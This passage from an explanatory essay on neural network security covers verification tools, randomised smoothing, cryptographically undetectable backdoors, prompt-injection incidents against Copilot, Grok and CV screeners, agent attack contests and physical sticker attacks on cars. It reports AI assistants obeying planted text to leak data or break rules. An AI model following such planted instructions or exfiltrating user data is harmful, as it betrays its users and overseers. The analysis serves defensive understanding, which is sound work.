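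Splitting $h_2$ into its two cases solves the problem. If $h_2$ is zero, $x_2$ is at most $x_1/3$, so the output $2x_1 - x_2$ is at least $5x_1/3$. If $h_2$ is positive, $x_2$ is more than $x_1/3$, and the output, now $x_1 + 2x_2$, is again at least $5x_1/3$. Since $x_1$ is at least 0.4, the output is at least $2/3$ in both cases, and the certificate holds. The best current tools use the same approach. They calculate bounds tighter than intervals, split a unit wherever the bounds are too loose, and calculate again.

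### What the tools could handle in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on took place in July 2026. Its overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the tasks:

| Networks | Weights per network | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
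| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

The tool had just under two minutes to check each ACAS Xu property. In the original work, some properties had taken days and some runs never finished. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were the hardest of the five, although they were tiny and the attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness step. Some of the VGG-16 problems, by contrast, let the attacker change only one pixel. The photograph benchmarks also left out pictures that a basic method could already certify, so the tools would do better on a random sample.

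Certified accuracy is another measure: the share of test pictures that a network gets right with a certificate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained for certifiable robustness. One network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% against changes of up to 2 brightness steps. For another, trained against changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An ordinary network gets about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, so training for certifiable robustness currently lowers accuracy a lot.

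These figures are imprecise because computing time is limited. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the pictures for the 2-step network, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%. A wider version of the network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of its pictures. These results therefore don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

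The tools are conventional software and have their own bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark that its own developers had proposed and that contained well-hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, decided all 200 transformer problems, but hardly any of them had known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly certified everything would have scored just as well. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks. Even a correct proof may not hold exactly for the network in use, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

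### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without looking inside the network, so it works for networks that are too large for these tools. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the classifier $f$ on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=k\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

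Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input number. If the most common answer has probability $p$, it can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by a straight-line distance of less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a share $p$ of a bell curve below it. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

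The proof uses the worst classifier compatible with $p$. Among all classifiers that give the answer on 90% of the noisy copies, the one whose share for that answer falls fastest as the picture moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. That boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the original picture, because at any other distance it would not cut off exactly 10% of the noise. When the attacker has moved the picture that far, a distance of 0.64, its centre is on the boundary and the answer's share has fallen to one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a tight form of this bound, which cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier. The formula above is slightly looser because it treats all the other answers as a single alternative with probability $1-p$, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness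 of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the operator has to estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

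Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a large change to a single number, but only small changes to all the numbers at once. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, it amounts to about 3 brightness steps per number, and over the 150,528 numbers of a larger photograph, less than half a step. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each number in their photograph by up to 0.007, or about 2.7 in total, so this certificate wouldn't cover their change.

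Other gaps would remain even with a much larger radius. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a photograph of a dog can have a valid certificate for "cat". Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only for test pictures with known labels. A certificate for one photograph doesn't cover another photograph of the same animal. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can change many of its pixel values enough to take it outside the radius, even though it still shows the same thing. With randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, so an operator who runs the original classifier once to save time doesn't get that guarantee.

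### Whether high dimensions make weakness unavoidable

The certified accuracies are well below what ordinary networks achieve on clean pictures. Better training might close the gap, or the large number of inputs might make some of it unavoidable. Several theorems support the second possibility, each under its own assumptions about the data.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which every data point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the network must tell which. The points are spread evenly over each sphere in $d$ dimensions. If a classifier gets a share μ of the points on the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

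$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

when the sphere has radius 1. With 500 dimensions and one error per million points, this is 0.21, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate another thousandfold raises the distance only to 0.27. The result applies to every classifier, however it was trained, because it follows from geometry. In a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small.

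Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result the same year, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They allowed any data whose numbers lie between 0 and 1, provided that the data aren't too concentrated. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where 1 would mean an even spread over all possible pictures, and suppose that the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures to that class. Then the probability that a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different answer is at least

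$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If pictures were evenly spread, nearly all of them would be within a distance of 2 of a picture that gets a different answer. That is small for pictures of 784 pixels, where two random ones are about 11 apart. But real pictures are very far from evenly spread. If a class fills only one part in 10^100 of the space, $U$ is at least 10^100, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 8.5, which is nearly the change of about 9 needed to erase a typical handwritten digit. The photographs that Salvatore and colleagues measured varied in only about 10 dimensions, so the assumption of a wide spread is probably badly wrong for them.

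Bubeck and Sellke connected robustness to the size of the model in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They assumed $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, labels that contain some noise, and data for which high-dimensional geometry works much as it does on a sphere. If a model with $p$ adjustable weights of reasonable size fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then, apart from constants and logarithms, the steepest slope of its output is at least

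$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A steep slope means that a small change to the input can change the output a lot. Roughly $n$ weights are enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For 1.28 million photographs with 150,528 values each, that is about 190 billion weights. VGG-16 has 138 million, which gives a minimum slope of about 37, on a scale where $nd$ weights would give a minimum of about 1.

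Large models aren't necessarily robust. The theorem gives a size below which a smooth fit is impossible, but a larger model can still be steep. It also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which may not be near a typical photograph. Finally, the theorem assumes that the model has fitted the noise in its training data, so it doesn't apply if the developer stops training before that happens. Nakkiran's network for black and white pictures became fragile only once it had memorised the wrong labels.

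Human vision is the best-known objection to treating these results as proof that robust classifiers are impossible. The theorems of Gilmer and Shafahi apply to any classifier, so under their assumptions people would have the same weakness. People sometimes misidentify what they see, but as far as anyone knows, changing each pixel by one brightness step doesn't make them see an ostrich in a photograph of a school bus. The most likely explanation is that natural pictures don't meet the assumptions. The objection isn't conclusive, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have never faced the kind of attack that fools networks. They can also look again or move their heads. Still, the objection seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims robust classifiers are impossible, and the theorems don't rule them out for real photographs.

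### Backdoors that an auditor can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a result about deliberate sabotage that requires no assumption about how images are distributed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing the last few digits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank can't detect this backdoor with any efficient test. The result has two versions, which differ in how much the bank can inspect.

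In the black-box version, the bank can only query the model. The company adds a second calculation that treats part of each application as a message and the last digits as a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the signature is valid, the added calculation overrides the original model and approves the loan. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and an auditor without the secret key can't construct one, so no efficient search will find even one input on which the sabotaged model differs from the original.

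This construction works for any model. Someone who has seen many altered applications still can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite a network so that further gradient descent doesn't change it. But an auditor who can read the model may notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

The white-box version is stronger, because the auditor receives all the weights and the training data and still can't distinguish the sabotaged model from an honest one. It is also much narrower. The main construction covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights $g_i$ are random and stay fixed:

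$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The company chooses a secret direction $k$ and draws the weights so that every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. Anyone who doesn't know $k$ would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) to distinguish the weights from ordinary random numbers. CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points used in much of modern cryptography.

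Anyone who sees an original input next to its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the white-box backdoor's key, a practical weakness that the signature version lacks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proof relies on weights from a known random distribution, which a fully trained network doesn't have. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an attacker without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples for the CLWE networks than the key provides, so the company gains little from its undetectable sabotage.

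Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks in which the first layer is fixed and random and compresses the input, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor is nearly impossible to detect, even with unlimited computing power, because the sabotaged weights have almost the same distribution as normal ones. Its effect is the reverse of the usual adversarial example. The backdoor's owner can use a key to make a large change to an input while barely changing the output, which could help to disguise one thing as another.

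These results also imply that no efficient tool can certify honest networks of the single-layer kind against changes as large as the backdoor's, even if those networks are perfectly robust. Such a tool couldn't certify a sabotaged network, because every input to that network has a harmful change nearby. It would therefore distinguish honest networks from sabotaged ones, which the theorem rules out. Smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the classifier with a majority vote, which blocks backdoors whose changes are small compared with the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

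An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule with this kind of secrecy if information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, when a rule was hard to learn, the attacker failed to plant it and the defender failed to learn it. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has enough examples with and without the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part.

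### Whether the cryptography still holds

The signature version needs only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography depends on these, and a company could switch to another signature scheme if one failed. The CLWE version depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed in a draft to have a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely linked to lattices. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) describes several refutations, including one whose main bound has been checked by computer, but Simon hadn't withdrawn the claim by October.

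On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. One contains a new quantum attack that works only on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of the other results strengthen the case for their security. The white-box backdoor relies on unstructured lattices, so the new attack doesn't seem to affect it. Even if it did, an auditor would need a large quantum computer to use it.

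The assumptions therefore appear to stand as of December 2026, though nobody has proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a white-box backdoor for single-layer ReLU networks, which depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. The lattice results don't affect it.

### Why proofs about ordinary software succeed more often

In theory, ordinary software is harder to verify than a neural network. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to checking for memory errors. If a dangerous instruction comes after a calculation that may never end, a tool can't rule out the error without deciding whether the calculation ends. A ReLU network always finishes and has a finite number of cases to check, so a tool with enough time can always settle a question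 about it.

In practice, programmers don't need a tool that works for every program, because they can write a program so that its proof is easy and change it if the proof fails. For the patched line in `fingerd`, the proof takes one sentence, because `fgets` stops at the end of the buffer. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a larger proof, showing that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, behave as their specification requires. The proof took years and assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

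Developers of networks can make the same kind of choice to some extent, by training a network to be easy to certify. But they often can't write down what the network should do. The rule "never write past the end of a buffer" makes sense for any C program, and SV-COMP (2026), a competition for software verification tools, has a category for memory safety. A zoologist can define a panda by its anatomy or ancestry, but a classifier receives only brightness values, and no known formula identifies pandas or stop signs from those values. A developer who had such a formula could use it as the classifier and wouldn't need to train a network.

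A certificate avoids this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled and requiring the network to give the same label to every image in a small region around it. Certifying a thousand photographs of pandas covers a thousand of these regions, but requires nothing of the network on a new photograph outside them. The requirement can also be wrong. If a region is large enough to contain a picture of something else, the network has to call that a panda too.

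For text, even the meaning of "nearby" is unclear. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe contains sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers reworded each sentence, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the versions. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box as the same question. Across this benchmark and a similar set of medical questions, the best tools proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. A proof also doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

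The specification is missing because of the task, however, not because the program is a neural network. A panda detector that people had written line by line would have no better definition of a panda to check against. By contrast, ACAS Xu works with distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could state what it should do, and tools have now proved or disproved all 186 of the benchmark's properties. Other networks in the competition predict power flows, and their specification comes from the limits of each transmission line.

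## Evidence from systems in use: prompt injection and physical attacks

Proofs and laboratory experiments mostly deal with a network on its own. In practice, people use networks inside products that read email, open web pages or steer cars. A wrong output does harm only if the rest of the product, or its user, acts on it.

### An instruction hidden in a CV

Most of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a language model to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements. One applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A person reading the CV sees nothing unusual,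 but the model receives the hidden text with the rest and may obey it, even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system.

The newspaper Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 academic preprints from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions, some in white or tiny type, telling AI reviewers to praise the paper. One professor defended the text as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. Nobody knows whether the instructions changed any reviews.

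### How programmers stopped SQL injection

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose the recruiter's website lets applicants look up their score by typing their email address, and the programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
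query = "SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE email = '" + typed + "'"
```

If Ana types her address, the database returns the row with that address. But someone can type `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the address early, and the database receives this command:

```
SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the website hands over everybody's scores. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the typed text separately:

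```
db.execute("SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE email = ?", [typed])
```

The database parses the command while the question mark is still a blank. It then compares whatever the visitor typed with the stored addresses. No applicant has the address `x' OR '1'='1`, so the database returns nothing. Like the length limit in `fgets`, this protection works for every possible input.

The recruiter's language model also receives two pieces of text joined together:

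```
prompt = "Score whether this CV meets our requirements: " + cv
```

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in a database query, because the instruction and the CV reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers do use special tokens to mark where their instructions end and a document begins, and ordinary code can stop an applicant from forging them. But these tokens are part of the same sequence, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. A model therefore tends not to follow instructions in a document, but it lacks the database's guarantee that a parameter will never run as a command.

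The CV is also supposed to influence the answer. A sentence about ten years of experience should raise the score and a sentence demanding an interview should not, yet both affect the output through the same weights. Sometimes the assistant should follow a document's instructions, as when a user asks it to do what a colleague's email requests. To separate instructions from data completely, a developer would first have to specify which effects each piece of text may have. That takes one line for the email lookup, but nobody has a precise rule for a CV.

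### Whether the confusion is permanent

David C instead compares prompt injection to the problem of the confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority lies behind each request. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

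Training could create the boundary between instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give a developer's instructions priority over conflicting ones from users or documents. Changing the model's architecture could also create the boundary. In *ASIDE* (2025), when a token came from data, Zverev and colleagues rotated the list of numbers representing it by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The same word then has different representations in an instruction and in a document, and an attacker can't change which one the network receives. The modified models separated instructions from data better and resisted more prompt injections on standard tests.

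This weakens the argument that prompt injection has no cure. David C is right that current models enforce no boundary, but predicting the next token doesn't by itself rule one out. The rotation gives the network a reliable label, but training still determines how the network uses it. An attacker can therefore search for text that the model follows despite the label, much as gradient attacks search for misleading pictures. The word "inherently" seems well supported for today's models but less so as a forecast. Some developers put the boundary outside the model, in code that limits its actions, and the tests of defences show how well each approach works.

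The comparison can also make conventional software look better than it is. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, long after its discovery, and is now rare on websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims in the 2010s. "Rare" seems too generous, given that in 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer product, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Parameterised queries protect only the programs whose authors use them, but they do let a careful programmer rule out SQL injection. Developers of CV screeners don't yet have an equivalent defence against prompt injection.

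### Data leaks from Copilot and Grok

Researchers have repeatedly used this weakness to steal data in tests of commercial assistants. In August 2026 the security firm Varonis described CoSnitch, its name for a chain of three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, a victim who clicked a prepared link started a prompt written by the attacker. Copilot could then send out whatever the victim had shared in the conversation, along with the contents of any connected email, files and calendars. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, and changing the password did not remove them.

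Microsoft learned of the flaws in December 2025 and fixed them on its own servers in mid-August 2026. It rated their severity at 8.8 out of 10. Varonis found no sign that anyone had abused them. In the same week, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned another report that hidden input had made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, send out a password. This may have been a separate flaw.

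The Grok case, also from August, began when a user asked xAI's assistant to summarise a web page. Instructions on the page, disguised so that filters couldn't read them, got Grok to send the user's name, rough location, subscription level and current chat history to the attacker's server. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, the security firm Adversa reported the leak to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. At the time of Adversa's account, xAI had published neither a patch nor a warning.

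Adversa's attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. A tester who sees the attack fail once has learned very little, although conventional exploits can be unreliable too. If the rate is 40% and five people ask Grok to summarise the attacker's page, the chance of at least one leak is 92%.

These leaks happen only when the model follows the planted text and the product gives it a way to send data out. That way out is often conventional software. TechRadar's description of CoSnitch as "not a bug in the code" is only half right, because people designed the feature that let a link start a prompt, and they can remove it or require the user's approval before the prompt runs.

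Later flaws in the same product family needed further patches. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described an attack that could steal data after one click. In December, the security firm Cato published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) explains that the attacker only had to send an email. The victim didn't need to open it, because Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary request. Depending on the attack, the data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no cases of attackers using them.

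Closing a route that data can leave by is worthwhile, since a misled model can then no longer leak data through it. But if the model still follows planted text, the next researcher only has to find another route. That would explain why new flaws keep appearing after earlier ones are patched, although Microsoft hasn't published enough about its fixes to confirm it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The published details suggest a more ordinary method than prompt injection, although some headlines said that hackers had turned the company's own AI into a weapon.

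Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the theft, blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and didn't mention AI. The fuller account came on 3 November. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the intrusion began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a false job offer, interviewed him and had him download a coding test that contained malware.

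On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and internal AI tools to reach the computers of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that one of these computers held a digital pass for installing software on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

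None of these accounts describes anyone misleading an AI tool with planted text. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they could probably give the tool instructions as that employee. The tool may have worked as its designers intended, like the debugging option in `sendmail` that the 1988 worm used. The evidence favours an ordinary compromise over prompt injection, but it isn't conclusive, because Binance hasn't explained what the attackers asked the tool to do or whether they had to get around any restrictions. The company has rebuilt its AI tools and plans an outside review that may settle the question.

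In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal reaches a similar conclusion. Apart from the use of the internal tool, he says, every step was conventional, and "none of it required a model". Segal calls the hack the first large public case of attackers using a victim's own AI. There was at least one smaller precedent in August 2025, when attackers tampered with Nx, a popular programming tool, and their malware prompted AI assistants already installed on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys.

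If a company gives an AI tool wide access, a model that never confused instructions with data would still follow commands from a thief logged in as an employee. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from both prompt injection and stolen logins.

### What case reports leave out

The Copilot and Grok reports show that particular attacks worked on real products, but not how often such attacks happen. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many planted instructions an assistant had encountered and how many it had followed. Companies rarely publish either number, and they may not know them.

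The 1988 worm slowed thousands of computers until their users noticed. A successful prompt injection can still give the user a good summary, while the logs show only routine actions, such as the assistant reading an email and opening a web address. To detect the attack, someone would have to compare what the user asked for with what the model did. A report of no known abuse is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially from researchers who can't see the vendor's logs.

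Reports also arrive late and unevenly. Microsoft knew about CoSnitch for about eight months before the public did, and other companies may now be holding similar unpublished reports. Copilot appears in so many of the reports partly because large companies use it with valuable data, which attracts researchers. Its number of published flaws doesn't show that it is less secure than an assistant nobody has examined. Conventional software has the same reporting problems, but after a flaw is published, an investigator can often find the faulty version on a customer's computer and check old records for signs of an attack. A vendor can change an online assistant overnight on its own servers, and outsiders can't get the old version back.

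### Public attack contests

Contests record how many attacks were tried, which case reports do not. Organisers give volunteers a set of AI agents, which are models that can use tools, and pay for successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 22 agents and 44 realistic tasks. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of these (about 3.3%) got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment.

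*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a stricter contest. Attackers could only plant text in material the agent would read, and an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its answer to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since had successors.

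A low rate per attempt offers little comfort if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 8 attempts. At 0.5%, it takes about 138. The lower rate is a real improvement if each attempt requires a new victim to open a document, but not if an attacker can practise on their own account first. In the 2025 contest, nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts when Zou and colleagues tried a selection of the best attacks. Those attacks also often worked on models other than the ones they were written for.

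The two overall rates are almost the same, but the tasks, models and conditions for success differed, so the similarity doesn't show that models failed to improve. Neither rate predicts what would happen to an ordinary user. Participants got quick feedback and unlimited attempts, and they ranged from experts to beginners, whose failures lower the average. The contests are good evidence that determined people can mislead every agent tested, but they don't measure how many such people are trying outside the contests.

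### Stickers on signs and roads

A sticker looks different from every distance and in every light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues dealt with this by looking for a single pattern $\delta$ that would work on average under many conditions:

$$\text{minimise } \ \lambda\,\|M\delta\| \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, t\big)$$

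Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, and $T_i$ fits the pattern to that view. $M$ confines the changes to chosen patches so they look like graffiti, and $t$ is the wrong label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the pattern small. Eykholt and colleagues used this method to compute black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it didn't control the car.

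Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S in March 2019. The researchers first tried to make the car's Autopilot miss a lane line, which required adding so much to the line that any driver would have noticed. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many worn and broken lines so that it would recognise a lane from very little evidence. They then tried to make it detect a lane that didn't exist by putting a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. Autopilot identified them as a lane and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic.

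If their suspicion was right, training that helped the car with faded markings also helped the attacker. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can take over at any time and should always be ready to. That is fair for a system that requires an attentive driver, but drivers don't always pay attention, and a driverless taxi has nobody to take over. The test shows that a sticker can affect a production car's steering, but a single demonstration under controlled conditions can't establish how reliably it would do so on a busy road.

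The following year, researchers at McAfee used an even simpler trick, sticking a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85, and the cars began to speed up. Mobileye, which made the cameras, objected that the altered sign could fool a person too, in which case it wouldn't count as an adversarial example. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake.

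The most useful newer test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in which Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-reading systems of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggest. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker must hide the sign during the whole approach. If an attack hid the sign in 85% of frames and each frame were independent, it would hide the sign in all of 50 frames only about 0.03% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the attacker's true odds are better, but the success rate per frame is still a poor guide. The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because the camera may need to see it only briefly.

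The memory is conventional code around the network, and it changes the attacker's chances without changing a single weight. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, study this effect in theory. They describe a car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, slowing down, passing and stopped. In each state, the attacker has a probability $\alpha$ of forcing a chosen action. If the attack fails, the car may still take that action by itself, with probability $p$. The total probability is

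$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop, which takes two steps. A phantom obstacle makes the car slow down with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $p = 0.05$, which gives 0.81. Getting the slowed car to stop completely is harder, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $p = 0.2$, which gives 0.44. The chance that the car stops in two steps is therefore only about 36%, although the first attack fools it 80% of the time. Choi and colleagues point out that a car designed to drive around obstacles might not slow down at all, so the attacker would need to fake a blockage across several lanes. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds. The model also assumes that the attacker knows all the car's states and the chance of success in each, and nobody has yet tested it on a real vehicle.

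### What real attackers do

Face recognition has been fooled both in laboratories and by criminals. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames with a computed pattern, and a network identified a man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of his photographs. The best-known real fraud used animated photographs rather than a computed pattern. Chinese prosecutors said in 2021 that two people had been fooling the tax authority's face check since 2018. They bought photographs of people, used an app to make the faces nod and blink, and fed the videos to the check through altered phones that bypassed the camera. They issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

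*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the same preference for simple methods. In one case study, the researchers examined 100 phishing pages for which a security company's image-based detector had given uncertain results. The criminals had mostly blurred, cropped or covered parts of a company's logo, or changed the page's appearance in other simple ways. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had calculated a perturbation.

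One would expect attackers who want money to use whatever method works, even a crude one. Spammers began misspelling words to get past filters long before researchers computed attacks on spam filters. A phishing gang can make a hundred versions of a page and keep those that get through, without knowing anything about the detector's weights. Much of the research on tiny perturbations therefore describes attackers who are uncommon in practice, as Spring and colleagues suspected.

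However, this evidence may undercount computed perturbations. A blurred logo is easy to recognise as a trick, while a well-computed perturbation looks like an ordinary picture, so investigators would find blurred logos more often even if both were equally common. The 100 pages were also ones that had made the detector uncertain, so they would not have included a page that fooled it completely. Computing an attack also used to require a specialist, but published code and AI coding assistants have made it much easier.

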